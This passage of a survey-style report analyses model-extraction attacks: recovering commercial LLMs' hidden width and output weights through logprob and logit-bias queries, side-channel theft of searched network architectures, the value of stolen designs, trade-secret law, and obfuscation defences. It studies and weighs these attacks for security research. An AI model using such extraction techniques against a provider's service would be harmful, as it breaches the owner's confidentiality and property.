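The most precise result against a commercial service concerns a language model's hidden dimension, or width. The model turns its input into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width. Its last layer multiplies this list by a matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but each set of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of the matrix. If the width were 2, any third set of scores would be a combination of the first two, provided those two weren't multiples of each other.

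Carlini and colleagues therefore collected the scores for many prompts and counted how many sets were independent. Once they had more than *h* sets, further sets added only rounding errors. The count was within one of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but a count of 757, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. An owner can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding small random components to its last layer.

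The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned the scores of all the tokens. But OpenAI and Google returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. By varying the bias, the researchers could work out the scores of all the tokens relative to one another. OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed the widths.

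| Model | Width | Query cost for the width | Query cost for the last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They recovered the weights only up to a change of coordinates, and they saw no obvious way to reach any layer before the last. They did not learn the depth of these models or anything else about their layers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

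### After the providers' changes

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Papers differ on how much providers still reveal. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most now return only the log-probability of the chosen token and offer no logit bias. But according to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose scores for the top 20 tokens. Practice probably varies between models and changes over time.

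Ellis and colleagues designed their attack, NightVision, for stricter interfaces without logit bias, where the attacker learns a token's log-probability only when the model happens to output that token. NightVision therefore uses strange prompts that make the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens, and sends each prompt up to a million times. The attacker keeps a set of tokens that have appeared under every prompt in a large set, arranges their log-probabilities in a table and estimates the model's width from it much as Carlini and colleagues did.

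The researchers tested this on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exact for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. For some larger models the error was around 50 per cent or more, apparently because even a million samples per prompt were too few.

The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per victim, 12 to 190 times as many as the earlier method. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. The width can therefore still be found, but the providers' restrictions have made finding it expensive and much less certain.

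NightVision also estimates depth, from the time the model takes to respond to long inputs. Ellis and colleagues approximate this time as

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the input, d the width, and α and β constants fitted to models the attacker can run. Timing inputs of different lengths gives the product L · d but not the two factors. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has the same product as one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048. If the attacker's estimate of the width is half the true value, the estimated depth will be twice the true value.

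For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by roughly 50 per cent on average, even when the attacker knew the width. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100 per cent. Estimating the parameter count also requires assuming a standard layout for each layer. Where possible, Ellis and colleagues looked up the victim's actual proportions, which an attacker could not do for an unnamed model. They tested no commercial model and acknowledge that the timing method has not been tried across varied serving environments. A provider's β would depend on hardware and software that customers can't see.

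Ellis and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Li that estimates a model's parameter count without any probabilities or timing. Li asks the model obscure factual questions, on the theory that a model needs more parameters to memorise more facts. The method does not reveal anything about the model's layers.

Interfaces that hide all probabilities can still leak information if they allow logit bias. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can recover relative scores by observing which token wins under different biases. In exact arithmetic, the attacker could not detect a constant added to every score, because it changes neither the probabilities nor the winner. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that this rounding can reveal the constant. They recovered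 the complete output layer of a small public model from its token choices alone, again up to a change of coordinates, but did not test a commercial service. Rounding might also distinguish some architectures that are equivalent in exact arithmetic, though they did not study this.

### Searched architectures

No query-only study appears to have recovered a complete searched architecture. Studies of language models have recovered or estimated a few overall dimensions, and studies of image networks have predicted individual attributes or chosen an architecture from a list.

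The most promising target for a first attempt would be a small public search space such as NAS-Bench-201. An attacker could train a metamodel on the outputs of networks built from its 15,625 cells. Even a perfect metamodel could not distinguish cells within groups like the nine above, whose outputs are identical.

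## What a stolen architecture is worth

Hong et al. and Lou et al. both justify their attacks by the value of the architectures they recover. Lou et al. call a searched architecture important intellectual property because finding one takes so much energy and time. But a stolen design is worth no more to a thief than the cost of getting an equally good one honestly, either by running a search or by downloading a published network. Both options now cost much less than the first searches did.

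### The search that a thief avoids

Hong and colleagues compare the 12 CPU-hours their reconstruction took with 40,000 GPU-hours of searching, or 4.56 years on a single GPU. But the 40,000 hours are for NASNet, and they reconstructed ProxylessNAS-CPU. In *ProxylessNAS*, Cai, Zhu and Han (2018) report 200 GPU-hours for their search on ImageNet. Hong and colleagues mention this figure in a footnote, but argue that it leaves out the computation needed to find the network from which ProxylessNAS starts, "such as NASNet".

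That argument fails because the ImageNet search started from the hand-designed MobileNetV2. The 48,000 GPU-hours in Cai and colleagues' table of search times are for NASNet, a competing method. The fair comparison is therefore between 12 CPU-hours and 200 GPU-hours.

TE-NAS, one of the three search methods that Lou and colleagues attacked, needs even less compute. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, score each untrained candidate on how easily gradient descent should be able to train it and how many linear pieces its output function has. The search starts with every operation on every edge and, in each round, removes the least useful operation from each edge. For the NAS-Bench-201 cell, this means assessing roughly 30 single operations, five on each of the six edges, instead of 15,625 whole cells.

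The scores are only a rough guide to trained accuracy, which had a rank correlation of 0.5 with the number of linear regions across NAS-Bench-201. Even so, the four-hour ImageNet search, run on one consumer GPU, found a network with 24.5 per cent error, slightly better than the 24.9 per cent of ProxylessNAS's GPU version.

Recent searches on new tasks cost more than that but far less than NASNet. *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) reports 16 GPU-hours for a search on microscope images of diseased tissue. Jeong and colleagues allow at most 320 short trials of up to one GPU-hour each, then train the best few candidates fully. The table converts these figures into money at about $3 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the cloud prices Yan and colleagues used. The GPUs differ in speed, so the amounts are approximate.

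| Search | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet, as Hong and colleagues count it | 40,000 | $120,000 |
| ProxylessNAS on ImageNet | 200 | $600 |
| Jeong and colleagues, short trials only | up to 320 | up to $960 |
| Tissue images | 16 | $48 |
| TE-NAS on ImageNet | 4 | $12 |

Stealing an architecture saves the thief the cost of searching for it, which is substantial for NASNet but only $12 for TE-NAS. Even to save $12, the thief must first get a program onto the victim's machine.

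Lou and colleagues' attack, NASPY, can take more computation than the searches that produced the networks it was tested on. In Chen, Gong and Wang's comparison, a search on CIFAR-10 takes 0.4 to 1 GPU-day with DARTS, about four GPU-hours with GDAS and just over one with TE-NAS. Training NASPY's recurrent model took 6.25 GPU-hours, not counting the time spent collecting the 10,000 recordings. An attacker can reuse the trained model on many victims, but the first theft of a TE-NAS or GDAS network would probably cost more than running the search.

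The thief also still has to train the stolen network. Cai and colleagues report that their search takes about as much computation as normal training, so stealing the design would save roughly half of the total. In many searches, evaluating candidates now takes the largest share of the computation. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) reports that training 100 NAS-Bench-201 networks one by one takes more than 15 GPU-hours, and that its search method adds only about 20 seconds.

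These figures leave out some of what an owner spends. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, found no reported figure for the time needed to tune the search for any of the methods they examined. Engineers also have to design the search space, and they may run many searches that fail. An owner's total cost could therefore be many times the cost of the final search. But once researchers publish a search method and its settings, a competitor can use them without repeating that work.

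### What the exact connections add

Lou and colleagues tested how much accuracy a thief loses by recovering the operations but not the connections. They took one searched network and made five variants that kept its operations and layer settings but connected them at random. They trained all six networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. For comparison, they also trained five networks with random operations and random connections.

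| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 96.82 | 81.07 |
| Random connections, 1 | 96.53 | 80.95 |
| Random connections, 2 | 96.44 | 80.16 |
| Random connections, 3 | 96.60 | 80.33 |
| Random connections, 4 | 96.57 | 80.90 |
| Random connections, 5 | 96.77 | 80.56 |
| Average of the five | 96.58 | 80.58 |
| Wholly random, average of five | 91.85 | 72.49 |

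On average, the wrong connections lowered accuracy by 0.24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on CIFAR-100. The worst of the five lost 0.38 and 0.91 points. By this measure, a co-located attacker who cannot see the connections still gets almost all of the architecture's value. Recovering the connections, which requires physical access, would add only a fraction of a point.

Even that fraction may be partly chance. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 networks twice on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, each network's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most. All five CIFAR-10 losses fall within that range. The victim came first on both datasets, but if all six networks were equally good, it would still have a one in six chance of coming first on any given dataset. Lou and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their test cannot distinguish a small benefit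 from none.

The test also used a single victim, and the five variants had the same operations as the victim. A real reconstruction might have the wrong operation or number of channels, and the paper does not measure the effect of such a mistake.

### Random networks do surprisingly well

Lou and colleagues conclude from the low accuracy of the wholly random networks that recovering the operations is important. In their results, having the right operations raised accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on CIFAR-100. However, their random networks did much worse than those in a larger study.

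Yang and colleagues drew 214 networks at random from the DARTS search space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 97.03 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best network reached 97.56 per cent and the worst 96.18, which is still more than four points above the average of Lou and colleagues' five networks.

It is unclear why the results differ so much. Yang and colleagues chose from the same kinds of operations, so the possibility that random cells had many deleted edges or pooling layers does not readily explain the gap. A weaker training procedure should have lowered the victim's score too, unless Lou and colleagues trained the random networks differently. They do not describe how they built or trained those networks. The study by Yang and colleagues is the better guide to what a random network from this space can do, because it used 214 networks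 and a published procedure.

The operations and connections of Lou and colleagues' victim network may not be worth much on CIFAR-10. The average random network in Yang and colleagues' study was slightly more accurate than the victim. The two groups may have trained their networks differently, so this doesn't show that the victim was worse than average. But it suggests that a competitor who knew the public search space could pick a cell at random and do about as well as the thief.

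Yang and colleagues also compared eight search methods with random choice on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight searched networks and eight random ones from the same search space in the same way, and calculated the relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

Here Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched networks and Acc_r that of the random ones. On CIFAR-10, DARTS had an RI of 0.32, so its networks were about a third of a per cent more accurate than random ones. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched networks were less accurate than the random ones. The largest improvement was 2.87 per cent.

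To find out whether the operations mattered, the researchers replaced most of them with deliberately inefficient ones, including 11×11 convolutions. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by only 0.18 points. The training procedure mattered much more, with longer training, more channels and techniques such as hiding part of each training image raising accuracy by over three points in total. An attacker can recover the number of channels from a side-channel recording of a finished network in use, but none of the owner's training techniques. On this benchmark, those techniques may be worth more than the stolen architecture.

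These results are for networks picked at random. Random search tries many random networks and keeps the best, so it should do better. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested it on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the next word better. Random search reached 55.5 in 1.25 GPU-days, while DARTS reached 55.7 in 2 GPU-days.

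That is a tie, because a second run of the same random search reached only 56.5. The older comparisons that made random search look weak tried very few networks. The DARTS paper's random baseline for this task tried eight in two GPU-days and reached 59.4. Li and Talwalkar's version, which abandons weak candidates early, tried more than 300 with the same compute and reached 56.4. A hand-designed network with an improved output layer beat all of them at 54.4.

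### Tasks where search makes more difference

Random networks do well on CIFAR-10 because researchers have spent years refining the search spaces for it. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as often matching or beating structured methods at a fixed budget, but its explanation mostly concerns grid search, which tries evenly spaced settings and is easy to beat. Random choice does less well on newer tasks.

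In *Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025), the best tree search found a network with a test loss of 0.54 and 48,209 parameters. Random search found one with a loss of 0.88, twice as many parameters and about seven times as many false alarms. A public, hand-designed network had a loss of 0.57, so the tree search improved accuracy only slightly. Its main benefit was cutting the number of parameters by 60 per cent.

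In the study of tissue images, random search performed well but consistently worse than the better evolutionary method. Similarly, *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which searches for networks that recognise emotions from images of the eye, reports that ten randomly chosen designs did worse on average than the searched one.

Jeong and colleagues found the largest differences. When classifying images projected onto a sphere, a standard image network misclassified 86 per cent, a design by human experts 67 per cent, and the network found by their method 39 per cent. Separate tests indicated that the gains on their tasks came mainly from the architecture and not from the training procedure, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. A thief would gain far more than a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy from this design.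 But the search method mattered less than the search space. Evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks, so a competitor with similar data could use the published code and random search to look for an equally good network.

An owner may also want speed, which ProxylessNAS searched for along with accuracy. Its phone version classified 74.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly in 78 milliseconds each, whereas an enlarged MobileNetV2 needed 143 milliseconds to reach about the same accuracy. On a CPU, the version searched for CPUs took 139 milliseconds and the version searched for GPUs took 205. For a company that runs a network billions of times, such a difference could be worth far more than the search cost. The random-connection test did not measure this value because it compared only accuracy.

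A secret design is most valuable when the task is unusual, the search space is private or speed matters a great deal. The published attacks covered none of these cases. The searched networks they targeted were public designs or new networks generated by public search programs. The *ProxylessNAS* paper, for example, includes a layer-by-layer diagram of the CPU model that Hong and colleagues reconstructed.

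### Using the design in other attacks

An architecture may be worth stealing even if the attacker has no use for the network itself. Hu and colleagues used the design recovered by DeepSniffer to create adversarial images. The attacker trains substitute networks, alters an image until it fools them, and then sends it to the victim network. The more closely the substitutes resemble the victim network, the more likely the image is to fool it too.

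The test used 100 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. The attack was targeted, so it succeeded only if the victim model predicted the wrong class that the attacker had chosen. Each attack used four substitute networks at once.

| Substitute networks | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixture of different families | 14.6 |
| VGG family | 18.1 |
| DenseNet family | 25.5 |
| ResNet family | 43.0 |
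| Extracted design | 75.9 |

Knowing only that the victim, ResNet-18, belonged to the ResNet family raised the attack's success rate from at most 25.5 per cent to 43 per cent. Knowing the extracted design raised it to 75.9 per cent, even though DeepSniffer had misread two layers and left several possible sets of layer sizes.

This is stronger evidence of value than the cost comparisons, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with a searched victim. The benefit could be larger for a searched network, because it may have no published relatives for an attacker to use as substitutes. It could be smaller if random networks from the same search space behave much alike, because substitutes drawn at random might then fool the victim almost as well as the stolen design. Hu and colleagues used a profiler to imitate the bus recording, so the test shows what an attacker could do with the recovered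 design but not how easily they could get it.

Lou and colleagues list two more attacks that a stolen architecture might help with, but they tested neither. One is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants harmful training examples, and the other is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The architecture is also a starting point for stealing weights, as in *Kraken*.

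### Who publishes and who withholds

Hong and colleagues claim that industry keeps novel designs as trade secrets, citing what appears to be a Google patent on an image network. That would be an odd example, since patenting an invention makes it public. In their blog post, they claim only that organisations have "a strong incentive" to keep searched designs secret, and they name no organisation that does.

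The 2025 and 2026 searches described above come from published research on medical images, radar, emotion recognition and general benchmarks, and Jeong and colleagues have released their code. Secret designs may still be common, because a company that keeps a searched architecture secret has no reason to write a paper about it.

Some language models also have searched architectures. In 2024, Nvidia described a search method called Puzzle, which turned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B into a faster model with 51 billion parameters. Nvidia released the weights, and anyone with the weights and the code to run them also has the architecture.

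Other researchers now search over the software around a language model instead of its layers. *AutoMem* (2026) describes a search for memory systems that help language-model agents store and reuse information. On a set of assistant tasks, an agent with no memory scored 65 per cent. Most of ten randomly chosen designs scored lower, although the best reached 69.7 per cent. A good design could be worth protecting, but the attacks described so far would not reveal it, because they recover a network's layers, not the program that calls the network.

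The leading laboratories differ in how much they disclose about their language models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's architecture and size, citing competition and safety. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 described the model as a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which only some parts run for each token, but did not give its size. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and full architecture of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, including its 61 layers and width of 7,168. Practice may have changed since these reports.

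OpenAI has treated even a single dimension as confidential. Carlini and colleagues left the widths of two GPT-3.5 models out of their paper. This shows that some owners care about secrecy, but not that they used NAS. It also doesn't show how much the secret is worth, since a company may withhold a fact because it gains nothing by publishing it.

### How trade-secret law might apply

In both the US and the EU, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US definition is in section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code, and the European one is in Directive 2016/943, which EU countries have put into their national laws.

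The evidence on random networks is relevant to whether an architecture meets the requirement of economic value. An owner whose network is no better than an average draw from a public search space might struggle to show that secrecy makes it valuable. The US definition also excludes information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, and a defendant could argue that this exclusion covers a design anyone could find with a four-hour search. An owner with a much faster network for an unusual task would have a stronger case.

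Both laws allow competitors to discover a secret independently. If two companies run the same search program and find the same cell, neither has stolen it from the other. Both laws also allow reverse engineering, within limits. Under the US statute, reverse engineering is not an improper means. The directive permits people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, as long as no valid legal duty restricts them. Someone who buys a smart camera and holds a probe to its chip could therefore be acting lawfully, unless the sales contract forbids it.

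A co-located attacker in a cloud has a weaker defence, because they have no right to the victim's program and observe it covertly. The US definition of improper means includes "espionage through electronic or other means", which could cover such an attack. The directive prohibits unauthorised access to files from which someone can deduce the secret, but a cache attacker never opens such a file. A European owner might rely instead on the directive's broader ban on conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

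The closest precedent may be an American case from 1970, *DuPont v. Christopher*. An unknown client had hired photographers to take pictures of a half-built DuPont chemical plant from the air. The photographers had not trespassed, but a federal appeals court, applying Texas law, held that the aerial photography was still an improper way to learn a secret process. It also held that DuPont did not have to pay for a roof over the unfinished plant to protect the secret.

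A neural network's owner could similarly argue that the law does not require expensive protection against every conceivable observer. But cache attacks on neural networks have been public since 2018, so a court might expect at least inexpensive precautions, such as not sharing a machine with strangers. It is uncertain how a court would rule, because no reported decision appears to deal with an architecture recovered through a side channel.

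### No known theft outside the laboratory

No one appears to have publicly documented the theft of a neural network's architecture through a side channel. In the studies described so far, the researchers ran the victim network themselves or, when testing commercial language models, had the owner's permission. Known cases of suspected AI theft involve simpler methods. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account.

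The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A cache attack copies no files, and the victim's program keeps working correctly, so the owner may never notice. A thief could train a network with the stolen design on other data and offer it as an online service, where the owner could not inspect its layers. Still, an attacker who can bribe an employee, break into a file server or download a comparable open model has little reason to reconstruct a network from side-channel traces.

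## Defence experiments with disguised networks

The owner of a network can try to hide its architecture by making it look like a different one while it runs. This requires changes to the network or the software that runs it, but no new hardware. Researchers have tested several such disguises since 2021, but mostly against attackers who did not know about them.

### Four untested proposals

Hong and colleagues end the paper on their rule-based attack with four ideas for defence, which they did not test. All four would operate inside the framework. The researchers set aside changes to the cloud because providers would have to alter their whole infrastructure and an attacker could still use another side channel.

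One idea is to pad the matrices with a random number of zeros before each multiplication and trim the result afterwards. A single recording then gives the wrong sizes, but an attacker who records many runs can cancel out the noise. If the framework adds between 0 and 31 columns, with each number equally likely, the smallest size in 100 recordings is the true one about 96 per cent of the time.

The framework could also run decoy networks alongside the real one. Hong and colleagues expect an attacker with many recordings to find the real network by looking for the sequence that recurs, which is how they found the blocks of ProxylessNAS-CPU. This works if the decoys change between recordings, but a fixed decoy would also recur and leave the attacker with two candidates. In both cases, the extra networks slow the victim down.

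Another proposal is to shuffle the order of independent operations on every run, which requires extra memory for intermediate results. Hong and colleagues expect this to increase the number of candidate graphs exponentially, but it could also reveal dependencies that a fixed order hides. In the four-node cell from the opening section, the 1×1 convolution could run before or after the pooling, which is on a separate branch, but only after the 3×3 convolution that produces its input. With enough recordings, an attacker could infer which operations depend on which from the orders that never occur.

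The last idea is to add useless operations, such as layers that change nothing or branches whose output the network ignores. Hong and colleagues guess that a few of these would delay the attacker by only some hours, while a large number would slow the victim significantly. But if the network runs the same useless operations every time, repeated recordings don't help the attacker. Most later software disguises build on this idea.

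### Changing the network but not its answers

A transformation that changes a network *f* into a network *g* is function-preserving if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. The attacks on architectures described so far do not reveal the weights, so the attacker can see an added operation but not that it leaves the output unchanged. Li, He and colleagues point out in *NeurObfuscator* (2021) that many of these transformations come from evolutionary NAS.

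The simplest is to insert an identity layer. Take a layer with the weights W = [1 −2; 3 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the input x = (1, 2). The product is

Wx = (1×1 − 2×2, 3×1 + 1×2) = (−3, 5)

and ReLU turns it into (0, 5). The owner now adds a second layer whose weights are the identity matrix I = [1 0; 0 1]. Multiplying (0, 5) by I gives (0, 5), and another ReLU changes nothing because no negative numbers are left. In general,

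ReLU(I · ReLU(Wx)) = ReLU(Wx)

The attacker records two matrix multiplications and counts two layers. For a convolution, the identity filter has a 1 at its centre for the matching channel and a 0 everywhere else. The formula in the *NeurObfuscator* paper mistakenly swaps the 1 and the 0. In the example, it would give the matrix [0 1; 1 0], which turns (0, 5) into (5, 0).

Some activation functions, such as swish, which divides x by 1 + e^(−x), give a different result when applied twice instead of once. In *ObfuNAS*, Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) therefore replace the second swish with x · t/t, where t = 1 + e^(−x). This performs similar operations but returns x unchanged, so they expect an attacker who times it to mistake it for a real swish.

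The owner can also add channels that output zero. In the example, adding a third row of zeros to W makes the output (0, 5, 0). If the next layer's weights are (4, 2), it originally computes 4×0 + 2×5 = 10. The added channel requires a third weight, which can be any number because it multiplies a zero. With the weights (4, 2, 9), the result is still 10, but W's layer appears to have three channels rather than two. Li and colleagues instead copy existing channels and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate.

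Finally, the owner can add a branch and multiply it by zero:

y = F(x) + 0 · G(x) = F(x)

F is the original operation. G can be a convolution or a plain shortcut, as long as its output has the same dimensions as F's. If G is a convolution, setting all its weights to zero has the same effect.

### A search for the most misleading disguise

NeurObfuscator combines eight disguises and chooses where to apply them. Four mainly change the sequence of operations. Li and colleagues measured the overhead each adds to a single convolution.

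| Disguise | Operations added | Extra time for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split the convolution into two | 1 convolution, 1 concatenation | 21–27% |
| Split it into four | 3 convolutions, 1 concatenation | 38–49% |
| Run ReLU and normalisation separately instead of fused | 1 ReLU, 1 normalisation | 14–15% |
| Insert an identity layer | 1 convolution | 39–89% |
| Add a zero branch | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

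The other four change the apparent size of a layer. They add channels, widen filters with a border of zeros, add matrices of zeros to the output, or change how the software divides a multiplication into blocks.

A genetic algorithm picks the combination. It starts with 16 random ones, runs the network with each, and passes the recordings to a set of trained predictors, which try to recover the layers. It then scores each combination by

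R = E / [ε + ((T − (1 + B)T\*) / T\*)²]

where E is the predictors' average operation error rate (OER), T\* the original running time, T the disguised running time and B the extra time that the owner allows. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The best half of the combinations produce new ones by mixing and random changes, and the algorithm discards the worst. The scores settle after about 20 generations. The formula penalises a disguise for falling short of the time budget as well as for exceeding it.

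The predictors are recurrent networks with CTC decoding, as in DeepSniffer. Li and colleagues trained them on recordings of random networks, 6,000 for small images and 6,000 for ImageNet-sized ones. The recordings came from Nvidia's profiler and contained no added noise, which favoured the attacker.

For ResNet-18, NeurObfuscator raised the error rate to 2.44 while adding 2 per cent to the running time. The original sequence has 18 operations, so this rate corresponds to 44 edits, whereas an empty list would need only 18 and score 1. An edit distance cannot exceed the length of the longer sequence, so the recovered network must have had at least 44 operations, 26 more than the original.

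Li and colleagues calculate the error rate by comparing the recovered sequence with the original network, not with the mask, the disguised architecture that ran. A predictor that read every operation of the mask correctly would also get a high error rate, so a rate of 2.44 doesn't mean that the predictors misread the operations that ran.

The 2 per cent is surprisingly low. The disguise that adds the least time in the table still adds about 7 per cent to a layer's time per added operation. At that rate, 26 operations would add about 10 per cent to the time of a network with 18 layers that take equal time. Either the algorithm found layers that take very little time, or the predictors' output included some operations that never ran.

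To test the size disguises, Li and colleagues trained another kind of predictor, a random forest, on about 50,000 recordings of single convolutions. It correctly predicted that a layer of VGG-19 had 64 input and 128 output channels. With disguises that added 2 per cent to the layer's running time, it predicted 207 and 93. Changing the division into blocks was the most effective single disguise.

A careful attacker might not believe those numbers. VGG's channel counts are multiples of 64 after the input, so 207 would stand out. The attacker can also get a second reading of the same number from the previous layer's output. Li and colleagues average the two readings when they differ, but a difference would be a sign of a disguise.

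### An attacker who knows the disguise

Li and colleagues trained their predictors on undisguised networks and do not report retraining them on disguised ones. They also published their code, so an attacker could disguise thousands of networks and learn how to reverse the process. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues did this the following year in *NeuroUnlock* (2022).

Their attack has two stages. First, a predictor like the ones above recovers the mask's layers from a recording. Then a second model, of a kind used to translate between human languages, turns the mask's sequence of layers into the original one. It treats each layer, with its type and sizes, as one word. To train this model, Ahmadi and colleagues generated 2,000 random networks, ran NeurObfuscator on them and used 80 per cent of the resulting pairs of disguised and original networks.

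They also built a defence, ReDLock, meant to leave no pattern to learn. For every layer, it has a 50 per cent chance each of splitting the layer, inserting an identity layer and adding a zero branch. It makes 20 versions of the network and keeps the one that the first-stage predictor gets most wrong. The table gives the average error rates before and after translation.

| | Before translation | After translation |
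|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator, 200 random networks | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NeurObfuscator, four standard networks | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock, 200 random networks | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ReDLock, four standard networks | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Translation removed about two thirds of the error that NeurObfuscator caused on random networks and about half on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. An error rate of 0.2 is far above the 0.03 NASPY achieved on undisguised searched networks, but it means only about one edit for every five operations. ReDLock resisted translation better, but the error still fell, so the claim that machine learning cannot learn its disguises is too strong.

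The disguises also slowed the networks much more here than in the earlier experiments. On the standard networks, NeurObfuscator increased the running time by 37 per cent on average, and ReDLock roughly doubled it. The test covers only sequences, because Ahmadi and colleagues assumed that the attacker recovers all layer sizes perfectly. Nobody appears to have tried training the size predictor on layers with disguised sizes.

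Ahmadi and colleagues also used the recovered designs to create adversarial images against VGG-11. Images made with substitutes based on the NeurObfuscator mask misled the victim 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those based on the translated design. Images made with a standard ResNet-34, one of the public networks in the same experiment, succeeded 88 per cent of the time, so this attacker would have done better using a public network than recovering the victim's design.

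In *DNN-Alias*, many of the same researchers (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) apply similar transformations but choose them to make all the layers of a network look alike. Their genetic algorithm minimises the standard deviation of the layers' running times and memory traffic, so it does not depend on any particular attack. They report an error rate of 2 against the ordinary predictor and 1.1 against NeuroUnlock, compared with 1 for an attacker who returns an empty list. They also report that the defence adds about 40 per cent to the running time.

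These tests used random and hand-designed networks. A searched network might be harder to disguise because its cells repeat. If the owner disguised all 15 copies of a NAS-Bench-201 cell differently, an attacker who knew that the originals were identical could compare the copies to find what they had in common. A single recording would then be as useful as 15 recordings of one cell. Using the same disguise for every copy would prevent this comparison but leave the owner with fewer disguises to choose from.

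### When the mask is the better network

Zhou and colleagues object that these experiments measure the wrong thing, because a mask can differ greatly from the victim and still be a good architecture. A thief who trains the mask doesn't have to keep the zeros and identity matrices that the owner put there, and can use the added layers to improve accuracy.

Their example comes from NAS-Bench-101, a table of about 423,000 cells and the accuracy each reached on CIFAR-10. They chose a victim with an accuracy of 77.2 per cent and looked for a mask as different from it as possible. The mask they found reaches 93.02 per cent when trained. An owner would have no reason to protect a network that scores 77.2 per cent when others in the same table exceed 93, but the example shows that a large difference in architecture is not enough to protect a network.

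ObfuNAS therefore searches for a mask that trains badly:

π\* = argmax L(W_π; X_val), subject to FLOPs(π) < τ

Here π is a mask the owner can make from the victim by function-preserving transformations, W_π are the weights a thief would get by training the mask, and L is the loss on the validation images X_val. FLOPs(π) is the number of arithmetic operations the mask performs, and τ is the most the owner will accept. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the mask.

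Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker recovers the mask perfectly and trains it as well as the owner could. They took victim networks from NAS-Bench-101 and from NAS-Bench-301, which covers the DARTS search space and uses a model to predict accuracy. The accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10, and the extra computation is calculated from the operation counts in the paper.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ObfuNAS mask | Extra computation | NeurObfuscator mask | Extra computation |
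|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, 1 | 84.61 | 82.65 | none | 87.11 | 437% |
| NAS-Bench-101, 2 | 89.63 | 87.02 | 14% | 91.73 | 326% |
| NAS-Bench-101, 3 | 93.67 | 92.94 | none | 93.53 | 19% |
| NAS-Bench-301, 1 | 92.86 | 91.74 | 50% | 92.87 | 3% |
| NAS-Bench-301, 2 | 93.81 | 92.46 | 47% | 93.76 | 6% |
| NAS-Bench-301, 3 | 94.46 | 93.14 | 31% | 94.41 | 2% |
| NAS-Bench-301, 4 | 94.69 | 93.68 | 20% | 95.65 | 6% |

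The figure of 95.65 is probably a misprint for 94.65, which the paper gives elsewhere for a mask with the same amount of computation.

A thief who trains an ObfuNAS mask loses between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, more than the quarter of a point lost with random connections on CIFAR-10 in the test by Lou and colleagues. The comparison with NeurObfuscator is less fair than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues left out two of its eight disguises and removed the limit on extra computation. As a result, two of its masks grew to more than four times the size of the victim network. Larger networks are often more accurate, and a thief who trained these would also get a much slower network.

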